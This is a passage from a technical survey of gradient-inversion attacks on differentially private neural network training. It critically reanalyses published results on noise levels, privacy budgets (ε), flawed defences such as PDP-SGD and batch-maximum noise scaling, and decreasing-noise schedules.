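*SPEAR++* counts a batch as recovered if its average PSNR exceeds 90, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.003% of the brightness range. In its tests with noise or several local steps, the threshold drops to 25 (an error of about 6%). Pictures at that level are still easy to recognise, but because the thresholds differ, the success rates with and without noise are not comparable.

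SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS and DreamSim compare features computed by neural networks, and lower values mean greater similarity. With batches of 256, the cleaning step of Carletti and colleagues changed the four measures as follows.

| Measure | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 12.35 | 14.78 | Better |
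| SSIM | 0.35 | 0.36 | Slightly better |
| LPIPS | 0.48 | 0.54 | Worse |
| DreamSim | 0.60 | 0.44 | Better |

They trust DreamSim because it agrees with their own inspection of the images. That is reasonable for judging what a picture seems to show. But a PSNR of 14.78 still means a typical pixel error of 18%, and an image can score as similar to the original on DreamSim just by showing the right kind of object. Comparing each result with unrelated pictures of the same class would show how much of the gain is specific to the private image.

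False alarms matter for the same reason, as Maciazek and Allison argued in the work on small datasets described earlier. One version of their attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers appeared to succeed 54% of the time, and another 39%. But the first also matched 28% of fresh datasets unrelated to the model, compared with 6% for the second, so ranking the attacks by success rate alone would favour the less informative one.

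Researchers can also pick the best reconstructions by comparing them with the originals, which an attacker does not have. Diana and colleagues point out that this matters most for tables of numbers. A person can usually tell whether a reconstructed photograph looks plausible, but a wrong age or income looks as plausible as the right one. An attack that recovers 10% of records is much less useful if the attacker cannot tell which 10%. When no noise is added, the cascading attack avoids this problem because its consistency check confirms each example.

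### Converting reported noise into ε

Many attack papers report the size of the noise but not ε. The zCDP formula given earlier, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives ε from the noise, with ρ = 1/(2σ²) for a single step that includes the target. With σ = 0.0046 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ρ is about 23,600 and the second term adds about 1,000, so ε is roughly 25,000. Randomly sampling batches of 32 from a dataset of 50,000 lowers this ε by only about 7.

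The noise level of 0.0046 comes from Bouros and Liavas's *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (November 2026). They attacked a three-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on ImageNet, with batches of 32 and a clipping bound of C = 1. They applied clipping and noise only when collecting the gradients, not during training, so they tested every noise level on the same weights. This isolates the noise's effect on the attack but does not measure its effect on accuracy.

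The attack works because the gradient of a fully connected layer combines at most 32 inputs, one for each image in the batch, while the noise spreads evenly over all available directions. The attacker keeps only the 32 strongest directions in each layer, which removes much of the noise, and penalizes the gradient-matching search when it strays from them.

*SPEAR++* reports noise of 10⁻⁴ with C = 2 but doesn't specify whether this is the noise multiplier or the size of the noise in the averaged gradient. The second seems more likely because the paper also describes the noise as similar in size to a typical gradient entry. The next table covers both readings. All values of ε are for one step at δ = 10⁻⁵.

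| Attack and data | Batch | C | Noise multiplier σ | Approximate ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR++*, CIFAR-10, 200 neurons per layer | 20 | 2 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 505,000 to 50 million | 75% of batches above PSNR 25 |
| *SPEAR++*, CIFAR-10, 4,000 neurons per layer | 150 | 2 | 0.000001 to 0.000075 | 89 million to 500 billion | 88% of batches above PSNR 25 |
| Bouros and Liavas, VGG-16, ImageNet | 32 | 1 | 0.00256 | 78,000 | Some images recognisable |
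| Bouros and Liavas, three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 1 | 0.0046 | 25,000 | Some images recognisable |
| Bouros and Liavas, three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 1 | 0.00817 | 8,000 | All methods strongly degraded |

None of these noise levels provides meaningful differential privacy, so the successful attacks do not contradict the theoretical bounds. They do show that the description "DP noise" is little help in judging how much protection a defence gives. Bouros and Liavas acknowledge that their noise may correspond to weak formal guarantees.

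The length of the noise relative to the gradient is also an unreliable guide to whether recovered images are recognisable. At σ = 0.00256, the noise in VGG-16's gradient was 5.6 times as long as the gradient, yet some images remained recognisable. In the smaller network, images became hard to recognise once the noise was about as long as the gradient. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, so even a long noise vector may be small in the few directions that an attacker needs.

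At σ = 1, a modest amount of noise for private training, the noise vector in the three-layer network would be about 220 times as long as the gradient. Bouros and Liavas tested only much smaller amounts of noise. Their results fit those of Hayes and colleagues, whose gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 also needed an ε in the thousands, although the ε in Hayes and colleagues covers a whole training run and the one in Bouros and Liavas covers a single step.

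### DP-SGD and a variant without noise

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested a budget closer to ordinary practice, with ε = 8 and δ of about 1/N, where N is the size of the training set. They compared DP-SGD with PDP-SGD, a variant that replaces clipping and noise with an extra term in the loss.

The first test measured how accurately the model classified photographs of food as hot dog or not. Half of the photographs showed hot dogs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The results are averages over ten runs.

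| Model | No privacy | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 25 | DP-SGD, ε = 50 | PDP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 58.4% | 56.2% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 61.4% |
| Pretrained ResNet50 | 88.6% | 84.4% | 86.8% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| Pretrained DINOv2 | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

PDP-SGD was the most accurate method for all three models. For the attack, the researchers switched to MNIST digits enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels and a network with four convolutional layers and one linear layer. They ran a gradient-matching attack for 200 iterations and measured the reconstructions by SSIM. Without a defence, SSIM approached 1. With DP-SGD at C = 1.2 and ε = 8, SSIM stayed very low and the attack produced only noise. With PDP-SGD, the reconstruction was practically identical to the one without a defence.

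The researchers find this surprising, since they describe PDP-SGD as formally private, but their equations explain it. PDP-SGD minimises

loss + κ Σ θᵢ²xᵢ²,

where θᵢ is a weight, xᵢ the matching input and κ the product of the squared learning rate and squared noise parameter. With both parameters set to 0.1, κ is 0.0001. The formula contains no random noise. It imitates the average effect of noise on training, which resembles a mild penalty on large weights and may explain the gain in accuracy. But privacy comes from the randomness, and a penalty leaves none. For a given batch, the same data always produce the same gradient, so the method cannot satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any finite ε and useful δ.

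The DP-SGD result should be interpreted more cautiously. The paper gives no noise multiplier, but for MNIST with batches of 32, a budget of ε = 8 requires a σ of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 over 20 to 100 epochs. That is about a hundred times the noise level at which Bouros and Liavas could still recognise some CIFAR-10 images. Even without noise, the researchers had to choose starting weights from which the attack converged, and in other tests it often diverged or failed on larger or colour images.

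A noisy gradient can still leak information when the reconstructed picture is unrecognisable. Suppose an attacker sees the noisy gradient and knows the whole batch except for one image, which is one of ten known digits. At σ = 0.45, the Gaussian bound from the section on theory allows this attacker to pick the right digit about 80% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. Gradient matching from random noise does not test for this kind of leak.

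### When the training set has only ten pictures

Maciazek and Allison's attack on trained models can succeed even at moderate privacy budgets. The attacker trains 2.56 million imitation models on small random sets of public images, then trains another network to reconstruct one of a model's training images from its weights. Training this network takes up to 72 hours on a single graphics card, and the attacker can reuse it against any model trained in the same way.

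Each CIFAR-10 classifier in this study was a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, with a new last layer trained on 10 or 40 pictures. A reconstruction counted as successful if it was closer to a training picture than a typical CIFAR-10 picture is to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. When the threshold was tightened to keep false alarms at 1%, the attack succeeded against 22% of the classifiers trained on 10 pictures without noise.

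For the private versions, they clipped gradients at C = 1.2 for CIFAR-10 and C = 4 for MNIST. On average, each training step used all but one of the pictures. They considered the attack defeated once its success rate fell to 1.5%, barely above the false alarm rate. The largest privacy budgets that defeated the attack were as follows.

| Training set | 10 pictures | 40 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ε ≈ 7.2 | ε ≈ 6.0 |
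| CIFAR-10 | ε ≈ 15.5 | ε ≈ 41.8 |

In the CIFAR-10 example with ten pictures, the reconstruction became very blurry at ε between 10 and 20. The guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest, because δ was N^(−1.1) for N pictures, or about 0.08 for ten. By the Gaussian formula, noise that gives ε = 15.5 at this δ gives an ε of about 28 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That noise would correspond to a σ of about 2.2 over 100 full-batch steps.

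This is hundreds of times the noise that stopped recognisable reconstructions from a single gradient in Bouros and Liavas's three-layer network. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the attacker's prior knowledge probably accounts for much of the gap. Bouros and Liavas's attacker starts with no examples of similar images, whereas the attacker here has learned what typical pictures look like and how they affect the weights. That knowledge need not be exact, since the attack without noise still succeeded 17% of the time, with 4% false alarms, when the attacker trained on CIFAR-100 pictures instead of CIFAR-10 ones.

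### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful reconstruction proves that the gradient or model leaked information about the training data, provided that chance and prior knowledge cannot explain the match. A failed attack does not rule out leakage, because an attack might still succeed with a different method or under different conditions. The accuracy lost to a defence is easy to measure, but how well the defence protects the data is harder to measure because that depends partly on attacks that may not have been invented yet.

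In Bouros and Liavas's experiments, noise harmed the Cocktail Party Attack more than their own methods, so a researcher who tested only the older attack would have judged the defence stronger than it was. To adapt their methods to noise, they gave more weight to neurons with large bias gradients, whose ratios are more reliable, and relaxed the rules about which reconstructions were allowed. For the three-layer network, they also cut the penalty for leaving the estimated directions to a tenth of its value, since noise makes those directions less certain. Finally, they stretched the contrast of washed-out images, which makes the existing information easier to see but recovers nothing new.

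Overestimating the batch size can help the attacker. On CIFAR-10 without noise, one version of their attack improved from an LPIPS of 0.161 to 0.034 when it assumed a batch of 32 instead of the true 16, because the extra slots gave the search more chances to find every image. Some of the gain depends on picking out the best 16 results, which they expect an attacker can do by eye when the data are images.

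No published work tests the cascading attack on noisy gradients. In its present form it would probably struggle, because its consistency check requires exact equality and each imperfect subtraction passes its error on to later recoveries. An attacker might replace the exact check with a statistical one. That version would need a separate experiment, because it could succeed under noise even if the current attack fails.

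The gradient experiments in this section also use one gradient at a time, so unlike the work of Hayes and colleagues, they do not test an attacker who combines many steps. The formal guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has tried. Experiments are most useful for finding broken defences, such as PDP-SGD, and for showing how close real attackers come to the limit set by the guarantee.

### Do gradients leak more early in training?

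In 2020 Wei and colleagues claimed that gradients from early training leak more than later ones, which would be a reason to use a noise schedule that adds the most noise at the start. Whether the claim holds depends on the attack, the noise and the clipping bound.

The single neuron from the first section shows why. Its gradient was the inputs multiplied by a common factor of −0.4, and dividing by the bias entry cancelled the factor. Without noise, the division still recovers the inputs exactly even if the model later learns the example and the factor shrinks to −0.04. With noise of standard deviation 0.02 added to every entry, the error in a recovered input is roughly the noise divided by the factor, or about 0.05 early in training and 0.5 later. For inputs between 0 and 1, the reconstruction is good early in training but useless later.

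Clipping can remove this difference. A clipping bound of 0.05 shortens both the early gradient, of length 0.58, and the later one, of length 0.058, to 0.05, so the same noise hides them equally well. Early gradients are therefore easier to attack only if later ones fall below the clipping bound or if there is no clipping.

Attacks on trained networks show that gradients still leak data after the early stages of training. Bouros and Liavas attacked three-layer networks that they had trained for 20 epochs. They obtained good reconstructions from batches of up to 128 Tiny ImageNet images when the network used a variant of ReLU that never switches neurons off completely. With ordinary ReLU, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few for their method, and its results were much worse for batches of 32 or more. The older Cocktail Party Attack did better on this network, which suggests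 that the gradients still contained the information needed for reconstruction. Carletti and colleagues also attacked a pretrained network.

Other results give less direct evidence of how the stage of training affects attacks. Maciazek and Allison noticed no significant difference in reconstruction between training for 1 epoch, the optimal 32 or 48, and 512, but their attacker used the final weights. The high recovery rates of the cascading attack for an observing server come only from randomly initialised networks, so they do not show how the attack would perform later in training. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues chose weights that made their attack stable and likened them to those of a network after a few epochs, which suggests that the very first steps are not always the easiest to attack.

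None of these experiments tests the same attack on the same images at successive stages of one training run. The evidence supports the claim that, with noise of constant size, a record becomes harder to recover once its clipped gradient gets shorter. This claim is narrower than the one from 2020.

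## The Wei and Liu experiment: constant noise against decreasing noise

In the 2021 study that supplied the privacy accounting example above, Wei and Liu argue that DP-SGD with constant settings loses accuracy needlessly and still lets attackers reconstruct training images. They claim that early gradients leak most, so their defence starts with heavy noise and reduces it during training. On MNIST, they report that this lowers an attack's success rate from 23% to zero and raises accuracy from 96.0% to 97.8%, at the same ε of 0.82. However, most of the accuracy gain comes from setting the noise according to private data, which invalidates the stated ε. The attack results are also hard to reconcile with the noise that Wei and Liu describe.

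### The case against constant noise

As a model learns its examples, their gradients get shorter. *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) plots this decline for 100 clients training on MNIST. DP-SGD scales its noise to the clipping bound C, so the noise does not shrink with the gradients. With C = 4 and σ = 6, every coordinate of the summed gradient receives noise with standard deviation 24, whether the examples' gradients have length 4 or 0.4. Because ε depends on σ and not on C, Wei and Liu think much of the noise late in training slows learning without adding privacy.

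They combine this with the claim about early leakage, of which the attack experiments in the previous section support only a narrower version.

The federated study also argues formally for reducing the noise. Noise in the weights cannot change a model's prediction for an image if the noise is smaller than the correct class's lead in score divided by a constant, which measures how fast the scores react to the weights. Wei and colleagues infer from the shrinking gradients that this lead shrinks too. But a classifier's gradients usually shrink because the lead has grown, so by this formula a well-trained model should tolerate more noise. A better reason to reduce the noise is van Dijk and Nguyen's point that constant noise limits how close the model can get to a minimum.

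The attacker in the 2021 experiment is an insider who reads gradients during training, perhaps on a machine that splits each batch among several graphics cards. The insider may also have access to the intermediate models that developers save in case training is interrupted.

### Three changes to DP-SGD

The noise has standard deviation σS, where S is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the quantity receiving the noise. Ordinary DP-SGD sets S equal to C. Wei and Liu make three changes:

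1. They lower the clipping bound C on a schedule chosen before training. In the accuracy experiments, it falls in a straight line to half its starting value.
2. They set S to the length of the longest clipped gradient in the current batch. If that length is 1.5, the noise has standard deviation 9 instead of 24.
3. They lower σ on a schedule chosen before training. Later steps then use more of the budget, and training stops when the budget runs out.

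Wei and Liu tried linear, exponential and cyclic schedules for σ. Their full method combines all three changes and takes about 5% longer per step than ordinary DP-SGD.

### Design and reported results

Wei and Liu used six datasets. Four contain images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing in the same format), CIFAR-10 and LFW. From LFW, they took 2,267 training photographs of 62 people's faces. The other two datasets, Purchase-10 and Purchase-50, contain shopping histories with 600 yes-or-no features. The image networks had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

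Wei and Liu attacked the gradient from the first training step, using up to 300 iterations of gradient matching. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its mean squared error was below 0.70.

They also tested two earlier methods that adjust clipping during training. Quantile clipping sets C from the distribution of gradient lengths, and AdaClip adds different amounts of noise to different coordinates. The next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column gives the average error of the successful attacks on MNIST, except in the row for the full method, where it gives the average error of the failed attacks.

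| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LFW | Mean squared error, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 0.000015 |
| Constant noise | 23% | 25% | 16% | 13% | 0.547 |
| Quantile clipping | 64% | 67% | 47% | 49% | 0.097 |
| AdaClip | 72% | 76% | 58% | 61% | 0.033 |
| Full method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.886 |

Both adaptive clipping methods leaked more than the constant-noise method. Wei and Liu explain that they were designed to raise accuracy and did so by reducing the noise, which also helps the attacker. On MNIST the two methods reached 97.1% and 96.9% accuracy, about one percentage point higher than the constant-noise method.

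The full method was more accurate than either. Compared with constant noise at C = 4, it raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.1% on CIFAR-10, from 83.3% to 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 69.2% to 74.9% on LFW.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Wei and Liu also tested each change separately on MNIST, which shows how much each one contributes. The figures below use C = 4, the moments accountant and, where σ decreases, the exponential schedule.

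| Changes to DP-SGD | Accuracy | Does the noise depend on private data? |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant noise) | 95.96% | No |
| Declining σ | 96.03% | No |
| Declining C | 96.39% | No |
| Declining C and σ | 96.65% | No |
| Noise scaled to the batch's longest gradient | 97.73% | Yes |
| The same, with declining C | 97.78% | Yes |
| All three | 97.87% | Yes |

Scaling the noise to the longest gradient in the batch adds 1.77 percentage points of accuracy on its own, out of a total gain of 1.91. A declining σ adds only 0.07 points, or seven of the 10,000 test images. The two schedules together, without scaling to the longest gradient, add 0.69 points.

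Scaling the noise to the batch maximum, the length of the longest gradient in the batch, helps so much because a high clipping bound C then barely lowers accuracy. With constant noise on CIFAR-10, raising C from 4 to 32 multiplies the noise by eight and lowers accuracy from 60.8% to 39.7%. With noise scaled to the batch maximum, accuracy falls only from 61.6% to 59.2%. A developer can then leave almost every gradient unclipped and still add little noise.

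Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, found similar results in federated training. The batch maximum raised MNIST accuracy from 95.6% to 97.9%, and a declining σ raised it to at most 98.3%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 63.3%, 64.5% and 64.6%. Their non-private MNIST model reached only 98.0%, so differences of a few tenths of a point in these experiments may have little to do with privacy.

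### The longest gradient in a batch is private data

Suppose that late in training every gradient in a batch has a length of at most 0.5, except for one mislabelled image whose gradient has length 4. With σ = 6, the noise has standard deviation 24 if that image is in the batch and 3 if it is not. If the model has 100,000 weights, an observer sees 100,000 noisy numbers and can estimate their standard deviation to within a fraction of a percent. The observer can then easily tell 24 from 3, and someone who knew the other records could notice even a 1% change in the noise.

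This breaks the guarantee because the measured spread almost certainly exceeds 10 when the image is in the batch and almost never does when it isn't. The inequality that defines differential privacy can therefore hold only if δ is close to 1, however large ε is. Random sampling doesn't help much over a whole run. At a sampling rate of 0.01, the image enters about 100 batches in a run of 10,000 steps, and any of them could reveal its presence.

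When a batch contains several unusual examples, as real batches often do, one person's record will only occasionally change the maximum. A privacy guarantee must still cover the person whose record does change it, who is probably unusual.

Wei and Liu anticipated part of this objection. They reply that the length of the longest gradient does not disclose that gradient's coordinates. That is true, but differential privacy must also hide whether the record was in the dataset. They add that composition lets each step have its own sensitivity. It does, but their own definition requires that sensitivity to cover every pair of neighbouring datasets, and the longest gradient in one batch covers only that batch.

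In 2023, Wei and colleagues offered a proof for the batch maximum "under certain forms of convexity". It assumes that S bounds the gradients and that the noise has the same distribution with and without the record. But when S is the batch maximum, the record can change S and therefore the noise, which the proof does not address. The proof also uses a noise density that falls off with the length of the noise, whereas a Gaussian density falls off with the squared length. It requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

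The batch maximum rests on a correct intuition, that most records affect a training step less than C allows, but the method itself is less sound. *Gradients Look Alike (2023)* uses this intuition to analyze DP-SGD, calculating how much privacy individual records lose when their gradients are small. The tenth of records with the lowest sensitivity lost disproportionately less privacy per step under the noise for ε = 10 than under the heavier noise for ε = 1, so more noise was not always better for them. However, these guarantees depend on the dataset and do not replace an ε that holds for any data. Other methods adapt the clipping bound validly by estimating it with noise and counting that estimate against the privacy budget.

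### What a 23% success rate means

The attack on constant noise succeeded surprisingly often for σ = 6. Under the Gaussian bound for a single step, a true success rate of 23% on MNIST requires blind guesses to succeed at least 18% of the time. The minimum is 12% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for LFW. Blind guesses of a photograph would be very unlikely to succeed this often unless the test of success were very loose.

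The threshold for a successful reconstruction, a mean squared error of 0.70, was loose. Wei and Liu do not give the scale of their pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey rectangle has an error of at most 0.25 against any image, so it always passes. If they rescaled the pixels to mean 0 and variance 1, a blank image of average brightness has an error of about 1, but the average of all MNIST digits has an error of roughly 0.7, so guessing that average every time would still meet the threshold for many digits. Under constant noise, the successful reconstructions had an average error of 0.547. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a typical pixel error of 74% of the brightness range.

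A loose test does not fully explain the table. The probability that a blind guess succeeds depends on the images and the threshold, so it must be the same for every defence. If AdaClip's first step had a noise multiplier of 6, the attack's 72% success rate against it on MNIST would require a blind guess to succeed at least 66% of the time. An attacker who ignored the gradients would then do far better than gradient matching did against constant noise (23%) or the full method (0%).

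Wei and Liu started quantile clipping at C = 4 and σ = 6, the same settings as constant noise, and attacked the gradient from the first step. Unless their code lowered C before that step, both gradients had the same amount of noise, yet the attack succeeded 64% of the time in one case and 23% in the other.

The attacked gradients may have had much less noise than the accounting assumed. Without privacy, the attack needed an average of 11.5 iterations on MNIST, 28.3 on CIFAR-10 and 25 on LFW. Wei and colleagues reported identical figures in 2023 for attacks on the gradients of single examples, so Wei and Liu may have attacked such gradients too. DP-SGD adds noise to a sum of gradients and never releases the gradient of a single example by itself. If Wei and Liu took a single example's gradient and added the noise meant for an average over 600 examples, the noise had a standard deviation of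 24/600, or 0.04. Relative to a gradient of length 4, that is a noise multiplier of 0.01, which corresponds to an ε of about 5,500 for one step. Leakage at that noise level would not be evidence against training with σ = 6.

This explanation is a conjecture, but it would also account for Wei and Liu's use of reconstructions at C = 1 and σ = 1 to argue that constant settings can leave images exposed. At a true σ of 1, an attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success by blind guessing can raise that chance to at most 0.33% from a single step.

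Their related papers judge similar results differently. The federated study of 2021 used C = 4 and σ = 6 as its defaults, and in 2023 Wei and colleagues described its settings as "proven empirically to be resilient". The 2023 paper also lists a defence with a reconstruction distance of 0.6991 as resilient, because the attack did not produce a visually similar image within 300 iterations. Under the 2021 threshold of 0.70, the same distance would have counted as a successful attack, if both papers measured distance in the same way. (Wei and colleagues call theirs a root mean square, but the formula they print has no root.)

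### A starting σ of 6 or of 15

Wei and Liu plot the noise of their full method with a starting σ of 15, but they report a starting σ of 6 for both the attack and the accuracy experiments. The difference matters because the attack used only the first step.

With a starting σ of 6, the full method cannot be noisier than constant noise at the first step, because both have the same σ and the longest clipped gradient is never longer than C. Heavier noise therefore cannot explain why the success rate fell from 23% to zero. The value of σ also cannot have fallen much afterwards, because the budget under the straight-line schedule ran out after 9,450 steps instead of 10,000, which implies a final σ of about 5.7.

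With a starting σ of 15, the first step could be up to 2.5 times as noisy as under constant noise. For an attacker whose blind guesses succeed 18% of the time, that increase lowers the upper bound on the success rate from 23% to 20%. No amount of noise can lower the best attack's success rate below 18%, since the attacker can always ignore the gradient and guess. A success rate of zero therefore means that gradient matching failed, and an attacker with a list of candidate images might still have learned something.

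A schedule that starts at σ = 15 has to fall below 6 later to use the whole budget. In the 2023 study, σ fell from 15 to 4.85, where the upper bound for the same attacker is 24%, slightly worse than under constant noise. Attacking only the first step therefore tests a declining schedule where it is strongest. A fair comparison would also attack late steps and the run as a whole.

The 2023 schedule also has a privacy accounting problem. Wei and colleagues report that training exhausted the budget after 95 rounds of 100 steps when the noise decreased linearly, and after 100 such rounds when it was constant. But a linear decrease in σ from 15 to 4.85 over 9,500 steps uses only about 47% of the privacy charge of 10,000 steps at σ = 6. Either σ reached its final value long before the end, or training stopped with more than half of the charge unused.

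### Clipping by layer, and noise on the sum or the average

Wei and Liu clip each layer's gradient separately to length C = 4, so an example's whole gradient, across the three layers of their image networks, can have a length of up to √3 × 4, or 6.9. Their noise is still scaled to 4. Relative to the largest possible change, the noise multiplier is therefore 6/√3, about 3.5, instead of 6, and ε for the MNIST run rises from 0.82 to about 1.4. This affects constant noise and the preset schedules alike, so it does not bias the comparison. A developer can correct the reported ε by giving the accountant the lower multiplier. The higher ε also slightly relaxes the bound on the attack, because a success rate of 23% then requires a blind-guess probability of 15% instead of 18%.

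It is less clear where the noise enters. Ordinary DP-SGD adds it to the sum of the clipped gradients, as *DPDR (2024)* describes. Code that averages the gradients first must also divide the noise by the batch size, a step questioned in the PyTorch forum thread *Why divide noise with batch size?* Wei and Liu's pseudocode adds undivided noise to the average. The federated study of 2021 adds noise to each example's gradient before averaging. With C = 4, σ = 6 and batches of 600, these three procedures add very different amounts of noise to the average gradient.

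| What receives the noise | Noise in each coordinate of the average | Effective noise multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the clipped gradients | 0.04 | 6 |
| Each example's gradient | 0.98 | 147 |
| Average gradient | 24 | 3,600 |

Noise of 24 in each coordinate would make accurate training practically impossible. In a network with 100,000 weights, the noise would be about 1,900 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Training with constant noise reached 96% accuracy on MNIST, so Wei and Liu probably divided the noise by the batch size in their experiments, even though their pseudocode does not. The pseudocode also divides each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping and again when averaging, so it is unlikely to match the program they ran.

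Their public code does not resolve this question. The project's GitHub page, *git-disl's Fed-CDP*, lists programs for federated training and accounting, and mentions the centralised study only as an adaptation described in a paper.

### What remains of the case for decreasing noise

A clipping bound C that declines on a preset schedule avoids the problem with the batch maximum. Everyone can know the schedule in advance, so the size of the noise reveals nothing about the records. Lowering C also leaves σ, and therefore ε, unchanged.

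Decreasing the noise has only a small benefit over constant noise with a well-chosen clipping bound C. Wei and Liu tried starting values of C from 1 to 32 for each method, always with σ = 6. The table compares the best result for constant C with the best for declining C.

| Dataset | Best constant C | Best declining C | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.6% | 0.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.3% | 83.9% | 0.6 points |
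| CIFAR-10 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 0.2 points |
| LFW | 70.9% | 71.4% | 0.5 points |
| Purchase-10 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 0.5 points |
| Purchase-50 | 57.4% | 58.1% | 0.7 points |

Decreasing the noise improved accuracy in every comparison, which gives some support to the premise that noise scaled to a constant C is excessive late in training. But Wei and Liu don't report how much accuracy varies between runs, and the gain on CIFAR-10 is equal to 20 more test images classified correctly.

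When C starts too high, lowering it during training mainly corrects a poor initial choice. On CIFAR-10, lowering C from 32 to 16 gave 50.7% accuracy, while keeping it at 16 throughout gave 53.8%. When C started at 1, lowering it reduced accuracy on five of the six datasets, presumably because clipping removed too much of the signal.

A declining C can also shorten training. On MNIST with a starting C of 4, it matched the final accuracy of constant noise after 7,996 steps instead of 10,000, which lowered the stated ε from 0.82 to 0.74. The batch maximum needed 5,419 steps, but its stated ε of 0.60 has no valid proof.

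None of this makes early gradients safer. At the first step, a schedule that starts at C = 4 and σ = 6 adds as much noise as constant settings do, and Wei and Liu did not attack this version separately. Later in training, lowering C may even remove some protection, because gradients too short to be clipped then get less noise relative to their length than they would under a constant C.

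## Spending the same total budget unevenly across training

Adding the same amount of noise at every training step divides the privacy budget equally among the steps. A developer can instead choose an uneven split before training starts. In Wei and Liu's experiment, preset schedules with uneven splits raised accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. The possible gain depends on how much of each step's noise remains in the finished model.

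### Why a preset schedule costs no extra privacy

Leaving sampling aside, the privacy charge of a whole run is the sum of the charges of its steps:

ρ = Σ 1/(2σₜ²).

In *When to Spend Privacy*, Biccari and Song (2026) prove that this total is valid for any list of noise multipliers that doesn't depend on the private data, even if the developer releases every intermediate model. An observer who has seen the first t steps knows the current weights, so the next noisy gradient is an ordinary Gaussian release with its own privacy loss. The proof doesn't require these losses to be equal. If the list does depend on the private data, it must be chosen privately, and that choice adds its own privacy loss.

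A model with a single weight shows what an uneven split can achieve. Suppose the loss is a parabola and each of two training steps halves the weight's distance to the minimum. The second step also halves the noise from the first, which cuts that noise's variance to a quarter, but adds its own noise at full size. In suitable units, the variance of the final weight is σ₁²/4 + σ₂². The table compares four ways of spending a total of ρ = 0.25.

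| Share of budget spent on step 1 | σ₁ | σ₂ | Variance of the final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 2 | 5.00 |
| One third | 2.45 | 1.73 | 4.50 |
| Two ninths | 3 | 1.60 | 4.82 |
| Two thirds | 1.73 | 2.45 | 6.75 |

The best possible split spends a third of the budget on the first step and removes 10% of the variance. The reverse split is 35% worse than an even one. All four splits provide the same privacy guarantee against an observer who sees the whole run.

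### The case for decreasing noise

Noise added late does more damage in this example because fewer steps remain to correct it. Hong, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent*, prove this for a broad class of losses. They assume that the loss is smooth and that the gradient stays large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. Gradient descent without noise then multiplies the excess loss by at most a constant γ < 1 at each step. With noise, their bound on the final excess loss, relative to its starting value, is

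γ^T + A · Σ γ^(T−t) σₜ²,

where A depends on the loss, the number of weights and the number of records. The noise from step t shrinks by a factor of γ for every step that follows it. The schedule that minimises the sum multiplies σₜ² by √γ at each step, so the noise falls exponentially.

The next table gives the noise term for γ = 0.9 and a fixed total budget, in arbitrary units.

| Steps | Constant noise | Best decreasing noise |
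|---|---|---|
| 50 | 497 | 327 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 376 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 380 |

With constant noise, the term keeps growing because every extra step makes all the others noisier. With the decreasing schedule, it levels off because the early steps use almost none of the budget. The number of steps that training needs grows with the logarithm of the number of records N, so the decreasing schedule improves the bound by a factor of ln N. The lower bound of Bassily and colleagues does not rule out a logarithmic gain of this kind.

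Hong and colleagues also find that momentum, which averages each gradient with earlier ones, reduces the benefit. In short runs it can even reverse the pattern, so that noise should increase during training. With common values (momentum of 0.9 and γ = 0.99), "short" means up to about 230 steps. Part of this reversal comes from a simplification in the proof. Without it, the influence of the noise falls for only about the first 30 steps and then rises.

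In a small experiment, they trained a two-layer network to tell handwritten 3s from 5s at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, using subsets of MNIST of different sizes and repeating each run 100 times. They set the rate of decay with randomly generated data, which used no privacy budget. As the training set grew, exponentially decreasing noise gave lower loss and higher test accuracy than constant noise. They also searched for the best number of steps, but did not count this search against the privacy budget.

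### Decreasing noise on standard benchmarks

In 2021, Du and colleagues proposed dynamic DP-SGD, which lowers both the noise multiplier and the clipping bound exponentially during training. In *Auto DP-SGD*, Chilukoti, Hossen and colleagues (2023) compared dynamic DP-SGD with plain DP-SGD at equal stated budgets, with δ = 10⁻⁵. They trained a small network from scratch on MNIST and fine-tuned pretrained networks on two other datasets.

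| ε | MNIST, plain | MNIST, dynamic | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, dynamic | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 94.8% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 58.5% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 92.1% | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 93.3% | 92.7% | 73.1% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 96.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 74.1% | 72.5% |

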